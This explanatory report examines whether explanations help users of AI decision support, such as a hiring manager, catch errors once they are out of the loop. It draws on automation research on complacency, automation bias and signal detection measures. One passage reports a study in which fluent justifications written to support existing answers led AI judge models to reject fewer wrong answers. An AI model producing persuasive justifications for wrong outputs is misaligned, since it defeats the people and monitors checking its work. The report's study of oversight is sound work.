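# Can explanations make AI errors manageable when users are out of the loop?

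## Explanations, supervision and being out of the loop

A hiring manager who screens job applications with AI software is a typical user of a decision support system, a program that recommends decisions but leaves a person responsible for them. The software marks each of several thousand applications "invite" or "decline" and gives a reason, such as the lack of a required certificate or experience running a team of the right size. If the software rejects a good candidate because it misread a foreign diploma, the manager is accountable for the mistake. The research field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI. It began largely with developers who wanted to understand their own models, and specialists in human-computer interaction later adopted it for users like the hiring manager.

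Suppose the software has worked well for months. The manager has seen thousands of sensible results with sensible reasons, and today's batch contains a handful of wrong ones. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, use the recruiting case to argue that an explanation might help her notice an error in one application, but that she might still miss errors in a long stream of applications. They report no experiment. The argument rests on a much older finding, known as the out-of-the-loop performance problem, that people who only supervise a machine that usually works become worse at noticing its failures and taking over.

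### Kinds of explanation

Here, an explanation is information shown with an output to tell the user why the system produced it or why she should accept it. An explanation can serve one of these purposes without serving the other, and common kinds of explanation differ in how well they serve each.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the result. For one applicant, eight years of experience might add 12 points and a gap in the employment history might subtract 9. A heatmap shows these numbers as colours over a text or an image, so the manager can see which words of a cover letter raised or lowered the score. Software can also explain a result by showing similar cases, such as earlier applicants with comparable careers and how they fared. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts in which people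 could consult heatmaps and examples of this sort. A counterfactual names a change in the input that would have altered the result. For example, this applicant would have received an "invite" with one more year of experience.

Language models have added explanations in prose. A written justification argues for the result, for instance by explaining why the applicant's background in retail does not suit a post in logistics. A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes before its final answer, which some products show in full or in summary. For the same applicant, it might list the requirements of the post, consider each in turn and arrive at "decline". The two can look alike on the screen, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in the test material for *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. A model produced each trace together with its answer,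 but wrote each justification for an existing answer, without access to the trace. Such a justification can be fluent and coherent even when the answer is wrong, because the model's only task was to support that answer.

Users have less time to read explanations in a moving car. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) describes earlier experiments with "why" messages, such as "obstacle ahead", and "how" messages about the car's action, such as braking.

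A confidence score gives the software's own estimate of how likely a result is to be right, while an explanation gives the reasons for the result. A manager who sees "87%" beside "decline" gets only the estimate. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, recommends providing both. Confidence scores help operators assess how reliable an output is, and a clear rationale lets them judge whether the logic behind it is sound. A low score can send the manager to an application she would have passed over, while a reason helps only once she is reading that application. The accuracy figure in the sales brochure differs from both because it describes the software's performance over many applications, not whether the result on her screen is wrong.

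### In, on and out of the loop

The word "loop" probably comes from control engineering, where a controller repeatedly senses a machine's state and acts on it. Driving researchers borrowed the word and used it loosely. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, report that even the human factors specialists in their working group disagreed at first about what the loop was. The group settled on a definition based on whether the driver physically controls the vehicle and whether she monitors the driving situation.

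A driver who steers and follows the traffic is in the loop. If she lets the automation steer but keeps following the traffic, she is on the loop. If she then picks up her phone, she is out of the loop. Merat and colleagues also count a driver as out of the loop if she is steering but her mind is elsewhere, because she isn't monitoring the situation.

For them, monitoring requires situation awareness, which means the driver has to perceive what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. They also treat the three positions as regions on a continuum, so a system that steers but passes continuous forces back through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop. They consider only systems whose makers count on a human supervisor, which excludes crashes caused by automation designed to run without supervision. The hiring manager's case is included, because her employer counts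 on her to catch the software's mistakes.

Three people in her department, a drafter, a reviewer and an approver, show how the terms apply to office work, where the task is assessing applicants instead of steering. The drafter is in the loop because she reads applications and writes the assessments herself, with an AI assistant that proposes sentences for her to accept or change. The reviewer is on the loop because she receives finished results, opens every application and compares it with the result and the reason. The approver receives the same results in batches of fifty and clicks "approve" without opening any of them. He is out of the loop because he neither assesses applicants nor monitors the software that does.

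On the company's process chart, however, the approver is the "human in the loop", since no rejection letter goes out without his click. The EDPS rejects this reasoning. It considers a process in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, and adopts the term "quasi-automation" for this. It advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to assume that the system is operating on its own and to design oversight accordingly.

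In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of a related illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. An approver with four seconds for each application is in this position, even if he wants to read them. When the researchers tried their template for planning human oversight on a hiring process, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two formally appointed overseers.

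People can move out of the loop without changing jobs. The drafter can do so while still typing, by starting to accept every proposed sentence with a keystroke, and the reviewer may read the reasons closely in the morning but only the results by late afternoon. The log of clicks would not reveal the change. The EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who in 2017 introduced a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. That is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that they had stopped judging, because officers who carefully checked a good tool would also agree with it often. Reviewers differ from approvers in how they handle wrong outputs.

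### Measuring whether a user catches errors

An output is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose software correctly assesses 95% of 2,000 applications, and the reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong results and 5% of the right ones.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Result is right (1,900) | 1,805 correct acceptances | 95 false overrides |
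| Result is wrong (100) | 40 missed errors | 60 caught errors |

The missed errors are cases of overreliance, in which the user accepts a wrong output. False overrides are the opposite failure, in which the user rejects a correct output or makes it worse.

Accuracy, the share of outputs that the user handled correctly, is a badly misleading summary of such a table. The reviewer was correct in 1,865 cases out of 2,000, or about 93%. The approver scored higher, with 1,900 correct cases, or 95%, even though he accepted everything and caught no errors. This happens because right results outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one, so a small rate of false overrides adds more mistakes than a large rate of catches removes. Accuracy also gives false overrides and misses the same weight, which few workplaces would. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* points out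 that in a pharmacy, a false alarm about a pill may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong pill.

Cai and colleagues found the same distortion when they tested 14 AI models as judges of other models' answers. When the answers came with plausible explanations, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected fell from 42% to about 29% on average. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because they also rejected fewer right answers. One model's accuracy even rose while it caught fewer errors. The size of the effect in AI models is weak evidence about people, but the same offset would hide such an effect in a human reviewer's overall accuracy.

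Accuracy mixes together sensitivity, or how well a person can detect errors, and response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence for one. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who oversee AI.

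The theory pictures the reviewer's impressions as a scale of suspicion. Wrong results arouse more suspicion on average than right ones, though the two groups overlap, and she rejects whatever passes a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, on the assumption that suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both. The two rejection rates are enough to calculate it:

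d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the reviewer, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9. Her threshold is half the sum of these two values, or about −0.7. In the convention that Cai and colleagues use, lower values mean a greater willingness to accept, so she leans clearly towards acceptance.

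If her employer warns her about the software and she begins to reject 85% of wrong results and 19% of right ones, she catches 85 errors instead of 60, but her false overrides rise from 95 to 361. Her d′ is still about 1.9, so she has become more suspicious but no better at telling good results from bad. A colleague who rejected 30% of all results at random would have a d′ of zero. The approver's two rates are both zero, so the formula gives no finite value for him. His record contains no evidence that he can tell good results from bad, though he might do it well if he looked.

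An experiment on explanations therefore has to report both sensitivity (d′) and threshold, or at least both rejection rates. An explanation that reassures the user will lead her to override fewer correct outputs, and one that unsettles her will lead her to catch more errors, but either can happen with d′ unchanged. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) applies the method to a different task, telling real images from AI-generated ones. The analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, while the shift in their threshold was small and not statistically significant. Measuring both mattered because the training session contained 50 generated images and only 7 real ones, so it could have simply taught the analysts to answer "AI" more often. A person's sensitivity can also vary from trial to trial. In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the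 influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, it was lower when the AI's prediction was wrong, which is when users needed it most.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which outputs are wrong. Experimenters usually choose tasks with a known answer, but in hiring, two competent managers can disagree about the same applicant. Zhang and colleagues also count as errors any results that the user would have disagreed with if she had done the task herself. Unfairness is even harder to identify. Langer and colleagues note that one must first choose a standard of fairness, and a bias against some group of applicants may show only across many decisions, each of which looks defensible when read with its explanation.

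Catching individual errors is also different from noticing that a system has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, including final-year medical students, classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90% to zero. In the last ten trials every recommendation was wrong, and participants rejected 58% of them. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. They received no explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped.

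Schlicker and colleagues required an answer on every recording, but the hiring manager does not have to open every application. The share of errors she catches therefore depends on both the inspection rate, which is the share of outputs she examines, and the detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs she recognises among those she examines. If she opens one application in five, chosen at random, she will see about 20 of the 100 wrong results. At a detection rate of 60%, she will catch about 12 of them. Even with perfect explanations and perfect attention, she would catch only about 20.

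## Why people out of the loop miss errors

Leaving the work to software can lower the hiring manager's inspection rate or her detection rate. She may stop opening applications, in which case her ability to judge them makes no difference. Or she may open every application but no longer be able to tell a good assessment from a bad one, because she hasn't assessed an applicant herself for two years. These failures need different remedies. Reminders to open the files could help with the first, and a refresher course on foreign diplomas could help with the second.

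Most of the evidence comes from cockpits, control rooms and laboratory simulations of them, and some of it is decades old. People in those settings often have only seconds or minutes to act on a process that keeps changing, whereas an application stays the same while someone reads it. Some findings therefore apply to office work better than others.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial process control by a psychologist at University College London. It argues from earlier research and reports no new experiment.

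A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much of the plant as possible and leaves operators the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Operators usually still have to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't. Bainbridge argues that automation takes away what a person needs to do these two jobs.

Taking over a process requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings it to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. The sense of timing fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. If the readings swing after he takes over, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has overcorrected. He also takes over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation.

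The operator must also work out what has gone wrong. People retrieve knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The same may happen in hiring if the manager learned to judge applicants before the software arrived and her successor did not.

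Even skilled operators need to know the current state of the process. They keep in mind predictions about what the plant will do next and decisions about how to respond, which take time to build up. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act quickly after an alarm has only minimal information. This lack of time is a bigger problem for anyone who has to intervene in software halfway through a long task than for a hiring manager, who can usually spend another half hour on a difficult application.

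Bainbridge concludes that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person, to more variables and with more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following them. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for preferring their own view when it differs from the computer's decision.

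That verdict is too strong for tasks where checking a result is much easier than producing it. A reviewer who could never rank several thousand applicants by hand can still confirm in a minute that a certificate is in one applicant's file. Bainbridge also suggests a remedy for cases where the operator has to monitor the details of the computer's decisions. The computer should use methods and criteria that he can follow, at a pace he can keep up with, even if that is technically less efficient. Otherwise, when he disagrees with a result, he cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement began. Because this requirement applies to how the computer reaches its decisions, an explanation attached to a finished result meets it only if it accurately describes the steps that produced the result.

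Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which people performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. A reviewer who fully redoes each assessment avoids most of the problems in this section, but her employer gains nothing from the software.

Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Because these systems rarely need a person to step in, their operators get the least practice on the job.

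### Taking over after a failure

An experiment published in 1995 tested part of this argument. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialist knowledge to recommend or make decisions. The researchers varied how much control people kept, and then the system failed. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with lower situation awareness, and the level of control people had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. A later meta-analysis, which converted results from many such experiments to a common scale, gives this one a rank correlation of −0.84 between the degree of automation and performance after the failure, and the same correlation for situation awareness. A correlation of −1 would mean that every increase in automation made performance or awareness worse, and 0 would mean no consistent relation.

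These relationships are strong, but they concern how long people took to decide after the system had failed. Noticing that a working system has just given a wrong recommendation is a different task, and someone who is slow to decide after a failure could still be good at it.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, asked which parts of a task harm performance when a computer takes them over. They divided control work into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They then defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty university students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate as many coloured boxes of different sizes as they could before the boxes reached the centre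 of a screen. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students had to plan.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, control switched to manual three times, for a minute each, to imitate a failure. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. This is a standard way to measure situation awareness.

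When the system was working normally, students got through the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry out their choices. After a failure, students who had been queuing boxes for the computer took longer to regain control and got through fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley think these students were busy with future moves and lost track of the present. Levels of automation at which people carried out each action themselves made recovery easier.

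By contrast, students had better situation awareness, meaning they understood the state of the task better, at levels where the computer helped to select options or selected them alone, including full automation. This is probably because people who didn't have to choose had a lighter workload and more time to take in the screen. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the journal article on the experiment, also found that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer planned jointly than when either planned alone.

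The experiment therefore gives little support to a simple rule that more automation means less awareness and slower recovery. In the same meta-analysis, its degree of automation has a correlation of only 0.03 with performance after failure and a positive correlation of 0.60 with situation awareness. Which function the computer took over mattered more than how much it did. The students also knew when control returned to them, so they never had to detect a problem themselves.

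A short spell out of the loop may do no lasting harm to a person's ability to do a task by hand. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do three flight-related tasks at once: keeping a target centred with a joystick, watching gauges and managing fuel. For most of them, the computer took over one task for ten minutes and then gave it back, four times in all. The researchers found no lasting drop in performance when people resumed the task by hand. Only six people had any given task automated, so the experiment could have missed a small drop.

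### Passive processing, lost feedback and unused skill

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difficulties that do appear, and the 1995 experiment pointed most clearly to the change from active to passive processing. A person who assesses an application has to look for the relevant facts, form a view and choose, while a person who receives an assessment only has to agree or disagree. Kaber and Endsley call the recipient a "passive information processor", who scans information but doesn't plan or choose. People also remember material better when they have produced it themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. The drafter who wrote an assessment on Monday can probably still say on Thursday why the candidate's second job counted in her favour, while the approver may not remember the candidate.

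A written reason doesn't necessarily change this. The manager can read "declined because the required certificate is missing" as passively as she read "declined". She processes the case actively only if she checks the file for the certificate because of it.

Automation also removes feedback. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 that was gradually losing power in one engine. The autopilot compensated for the loss, so the pilot did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled, fell thousands of feet and nearly hit the Pacific before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects, and argued that automatic systems should instead fail obviously.

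Sometimes the feedback is present but hard to read. Slides on situation awareness by SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The aircraft followed its settings. A pilot flying by hand would have felt and seen the steep descent while controlling it.

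In hiring, the feedback is slower. A recruiter who invites a poor candidate may interview that person a week later and learn something about her own judgement. Automation removes this feedback because the recruiter no longer chooses whom to invite. An approver also never meets the good candidates she rejects, but that was already true of recruiters before automation.

Loss of skill takes longer than either of these and is harder to establish. Bainbridge's claim concerns months and years of disuse, but the students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment spent 40 minutes in the simulation, and the adults in the 1992 experiment had the automation for ten minutes at a time. Both experiments were too short for an established professional skill to decay, so slower recovery in the laboratory is not evidence of skill loss.

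A company could measure the loss of skill directly by having its recruiters assess a set of applications unaided before the software arrives and a comparable set, again unaided, a year later, and comparing their results with those of a group that never used the software. Asking recruiters whether they feel less sharp wouldn't measure this loss. They may feel out of practice but score as well as ever, or lose skill without noticing because the software's good results conceal it. Total output with the software running isn't a reliable measure either, since it may rise while unaided skill falls.

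### When people stop looking

So far, this report has discussed users who are trying to judge the AI's output. Often they aren't trying, and then their skill doesn't matter. The oldest explanation is a decline in vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's studies from 1950, says that people who watch a display that hardly ever changes can do so effectively for only about thirty minutes, however motivated they are. Industrial plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm stops working.

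Requiring people to act doesn't show that they are paying attention. An old remedy for inattention was to make operators write down readings at regular intervals, but Bainbridge objects that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An approver has more to do than someone watching a quiet gauge, because a new result appears every few seconds and needs a click, but people can click without paying attention too.

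Complacency means checking automation less than its possible failures warrant. It concerns how a person divides attention between an automated task and other work, whereas vigilance concerns how attention changes over time, even in someone with nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested complacency in a second experiment in their 1992 report. Twenty-four adults steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected any faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the person had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

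For half of the participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, either at 87.5% (it missed two faults per block) or at about 56% (it missed seven). For the rest, it alternated between these values every ten minutes. The researchers expected people to form an early impression of a constant system and stop revising it, and the results fitted that prediction. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks the people with variable automation detected more of the faults the computer missed. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while that of the constant groups stayed low. When the computer stopped correcting faults altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant groups improved but did not catch up.

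Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in the same kind of simulation. The difference in failure detection between automation with constant and variable reliability became substantial after about 20 minutes. People missed failures when they had two other tasks on the screen, but detected them very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whatever the pattern of reliability. This is the clearest evidence in this group of studies that failing to look is a separate problem from being unable to judge.

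Vigilance could still be a problem despite this result, because sessions lasted only 30 minutes and faults came often, which is an easier test than a night shift on which nothing happens. The participants were also not necessarily all careless. The researchers in the 1992 experiment had told people to focus on steering and fuel while also supervising the gauges, so those who paid less attention to the automated task were partly following instructions. Giving little attention to a system that seldom fails can also be rational. A low detection rate is therefore not enough to establish complacency without knowing how much checking the situation warranted.

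In the 1992 data, people did no better with constant automation that missed seven faults per block than with automation that missed two. If rare failures alone made people inattentive, they should have been more alert with the less reliable system. Within this range, whether reliability changed mattered more than how high it was. But even the better system missed one fault in eight, far more than most organisations would accept from a product. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit performance with systems that are at least 99% reliable, but they did not test any.

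Rarity can make errors easier to miss even for someone who inspects the results. In visual search, people miss a target more often when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. A shift in the reviewer's threshold could produce it. Suppose that months of good results make her more willing to accept what she sees, so that her threshold moves from −0.7 to −1.1. She would then catch only 44% of the wrong results she examined, instead of 60%, and override 2% of right results, instead of 5%. Her d′ would be unchanged. Her inspection rate would still be 100%, and a manager who saw fewer disputes with the software might conclude that things were improving.

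Drivers easily fill the time that automation frees with other activities. Adaptive cruise control regulates speed and distance but still requires the driver to pay attention to the road, while a highly automated car lets her turn to something else. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of the research, found that drivers who engaged in other tasks had poorer situation awareness with either system than in manual driving. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the literature on partial automation, which falls between these two systems, as mixed. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more with partial automation. Some found mental workload similar to that in manual driving, while others found suboptimal levels.

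The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Kaber and Endsley give the example of a 1987 crash in Detroit, where an airliner took off with its flaps and slats set wrongly and only one person on board survived. The crew relied on an automatic warning and did not check the settings themselves. The warning failed, and they took its silence as a sign that all was well.

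### Complacency, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem

Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, means following an automated suggestion instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It typically leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation. In the gauge experiments, people instead made omission errors, doing nothing when the computer failed to flag a fault.

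Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied commission errors with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an aid displays a diagnosis. For most faults, the operator can verify the diagnosis by clicking to open two to four readings, each visible for ten seconds. Unlike a hiring department's log of approvals, the clicks show researchers which readings a person opened before accepting the diagnosis.

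In two earlier studies with this simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The two figures differ too much for either to be quoted as the general rate of automation bias. In both studies, most of these errors came from incomplete checking, since participants' clicks show that they had not opened all the readings they needed. A minority had opened them all and accepted the wrong diagnosis anyway.

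That minority had the evidence on the screen. Manzey and colleagues distinguish two ways people can still fail to act on it. Some notice that the readings contradict the aid but trust the aid anyway. Others open the readings but pay too little attention to take in what they show, which the researchers call "looking-but-not-seeing". The hiring manager might open a diploma, glance at it for three seconds and approve the rejection without registering that the diploma meets the requirement. Her inspection rate would count that application as examined, so a record of opened files can overstate how much anyone has checked. Inspection and detection are therefore harder to separate in practice than in arithmetic.

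Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots used an aid to deal with ice forming in flight. The aid helped them respond correctly when its information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed it even though the aircraft motion they felt contradicted it. Their performance suffered more when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified where the ice was.

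Seeing an aid fail has some effect on how carefully people check it. In the earlier life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without verifying them properly. In their own second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that seeing the aid fail had stronger effects than seeing it work reliably. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, however, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The findings are compatible if seeing a failure reduces the bias without removing it.

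In everyday speech, people often don't distinguish between complacency, automation bias and the out-of-the-loop problem, and the same person can have all three. But each can occur alone, as three people in the hiring department show.

A clerk is supposed to compare the number of applications that arrive on the company's website with the number that the software imports. The import had always worked, so he hasn't compared them since spring and hasn't noticed that forty applications are missing. This is complacency, because the import makes no recommendation that could bias him and he is able to do the comparison.

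The reviewer opens an application that the software has marked "decline" because of a missing certificate. She shows automation bias when she finds the certificate in the file but still rejects the applicant, assuming that the software used information she doesn't have. She checked as much as the case required, and her skills are intact because she also assesses applicants herself every week.

People can have the out-of-the-loop performance problem without having neglected any checks. For example, a former recruiter has spent two years on other duties while software assessed applicants under a colleague's supervision. When the software breaks down in the busiest week of the year, the company asks her to take over. She works carefully and has no recommendations to follow, but she is slow and doesn't know what the newer qualifications are worth.

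An explanation would help these people to different degrees. The clerk receives no output that an explanation could accompany. The reviewer already had a specific reason and could see it was false, but she overrode her own finding. The former recruiter might learn something from the reasons the software gave for past decisions, if they were accurate and she had time to study them.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

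If passive work causes these problems, they should grow as the computer takes on more of the task. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given function or took on later ones. The functions, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation |
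|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in normal operation and worse performance after a breakdown, but the second relationship is weaker and less consistent. Five of the nine experiments found worse performance after a breakdown with more automation, while the others found practically no effect or the opposite. Five experiments found that more automation reduced situation awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement. All but a few of the experiments used students or other novices. The analysis converted results to ranks based on whether differences were statistically significant, so it does not measure how many seconds or errors a given step of automation adds.

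Its most cited suggestion is that the danger lies where a system moves from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was a seemingly near-perfect −0.90. But only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin laboratory of Manzey and colleagues. One is the life-support research described above.

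In the first experiment of that research, 56 engineering students worked either without an aid or with one of three aids. One aid only diagnosed faults, another also listed the necessary repairs, and the third also carried them out once the student confirmed. Students had trouble returning to manual work only with the third aid, so the harm began at the point where the computer started to act, later than the supposed boundary. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids. Leaving the choice of action to people may therefore preserve their ability to take over without making them check the diagnosis more carefully.

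Manzey and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Lorenz and others in which people who had used the most automated aid performed better manually after it failed completely. That aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time, and people used that time to cross-check its diagnosis. Differences in time pressure and practice make the comparison hard to interpret, but it is still a useful counterexample because the people with the most automation spent more time checking.

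The hiring software makes a choice as well as analyzing the application, since it selects "invite" or "decline". An explanation gives the manager more information about the analysis, but the software has still made the selection before she sees the case. If people need to make choices themselves to stay able to judge, an explanation doesn't remove the main cause of missed errors. If she misses errors mostly because she doesn't check, letting her make the selection won't be enough either, as the results for the diagnostic aid suggest.

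Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that findings of this kind predict much about complex workplaces. They argue that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. They prefer to build knowledge from research in complex settings. Their criticism applies especially to the takeover figures, which come mostly from students who had spent at most a few hours on a simulated task and had no career, colleagues or applicants to think about. It applies less to the evidence on complacency, which researchers have found in experts as well as novices.

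## What makes an error manageable, and the argument against relying on explanations

Zhang and Hußmann (2021) argue in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty* that users struggle mainly because they can't tell whether a particular result is right, and that an explanation doesn't necessarily settle this. Designers often respond to missed errors by showing users more of how the software works. That makes sense if users miss errors because the software is opaque, but Zhang and Hußmann don't consider opacity the core problem.

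### Opacity and output uncertainty

They compare a car's brakes with a program that sorts email into folders by a short list of rules about senders, keywords and times. Brakes are complex, and most drivers couldn't describe how they work. Lives depend on them, yet drivers don't ask for explanations, because they can be sure that the car will slow down when they press the pedal and that the brakes won't come on otherwise. The email program's user can read every rule and work out why a message ended up where it did. But such simple rules never quite match what she would count as, say, urgent, so she can't be certain that every message is in the right place unless she checks the folders herself.

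Zhang and Hußmann use the term "output uncertainty" for the user's uncertainty about whether a particular output is correct. Opacity contributes to this uncertainty, but removing it may leave much of the uncertainty. They make this claim only about people who work with a system's results. Developers who repair a model and regulators who check that it complies with the law may have other reasons to look inside it.

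The two examples show that users can sometimes do without transparency and that transparency can leave them uncertain, but not that it is useless. Someone who knows that the program files messages by the word "invoice" can guess that it will misplace one that says "your bill is attached", and can search for such messages first. The brakes are also a special case, because they rarely fail and the driver feels at once whether they have worked. Hiring software, by contrast, gets some applications wrong, and a wrong "decline" looks the same on the screen as a right one.

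A system can be predictable and still leave the user uncertain. Someone who rolls a die knows the odds exactly but not whether the next roll will be a six. Similarly, a hiring manager who knows only her software's overall accuracy doesn't know whether it is right about a particular candidate. The software's confidence score doesn't measure her uncertainty either, since software can be right with a low score and wrong with a high one. As Zhang and colleagues note, even a perfect model would leave uncertainty about questions that have no definite answer, such as whether to publish a borderline academic paper.

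Output uncertainty is a flawed target for designers because it describes the user's state of mind. A design is better judged by what happens to the errors. An approver who hasn't come across an error for months may feel no uncertainty, and a fluent reason beside each result may reassure him further, even though the number of errors hasn't changed.

### Detectability, correctability and non-criticality

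Zhang and colleagues propose three features of designs that manage output uncertainty well. The first, detectability, means that users can notice errors with effort that is reasonable for the task. A doctor might spend an hour on a rare and complicated diagnosis, but someone who handles hundreds of simple results a day should be able to notice an error with almost no effort. The second, correctability, means that users can fix errors with reasonable effort, given how often they occur and how complex the task is. The third, non-criticality, means that users can work successfully with the system even when individual results are wrong, and that a missed error does no severe harm.

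They don't say whether a design needs all three, but the example of a spam filter suggests that it doesn't. When an advertisement slips into the inbox, the recipient recognises it immediately, can delete it with a click and would lose nothing by leaving it there. When the filter puts a genuine message in the junk folder, she could rescue it just as easily, but she won't know it's there unless she looks. Missing it hardly matters if it is a shop's newsletter, but matters a great deal if it is a job offer that expires on Friday. The same filter can therefore make both manageable and unmanageable errors.

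A drug dose is different because the harm can be severe. Suppose hospital software proposes 10 milligrams of a drug when the patient should get 1. A pharmacist who compares the proposal with the patient's weight can notice the error and correct it. After a nurse has given the injection, noticing the error still helps, because the staff can monitor the patient or give an antidote, but correcting the number no longer undoes the mistake. The definitions leave out this time limit, which also matters in hiring, where the manager can easily reverse a wrong rejection only until somebody else has the job.

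An error is therefore manageable if it is non-critical, meaning that missing it does little harm, or if somebody can both detect and correct it in time. Designers also have to decide whose harm counts. A company with plenty of good candidates may consider it trivial to wrongly reject one, but that candidate misses out on a job. Errors that are harmless individually can also add up, for instance if the software regularly misreads diplomas from the same country.

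### The argument and its arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues argue that explanations address only the detectability of errors. Combined with the research on automation, their argument takes this form:

1. Explanations make errors easier to detect, but not easier to correct or less harmful.
2. They help a user detect an error only if she inspects the output and judges it well.
3. Users who are out of the loop inspect fewer outputs and judge them less well.
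4. An explanation restores neither their inspection nor their judgement.
5. Explanations alone therefore don't make errors manageable for users who are out of the loop.

This version is stricter than the original, because Zhang and colleagues question whether explanations alone could be enough but don't call it impossible. They want researchers to focus more on designs that keep the user working on the task herself.

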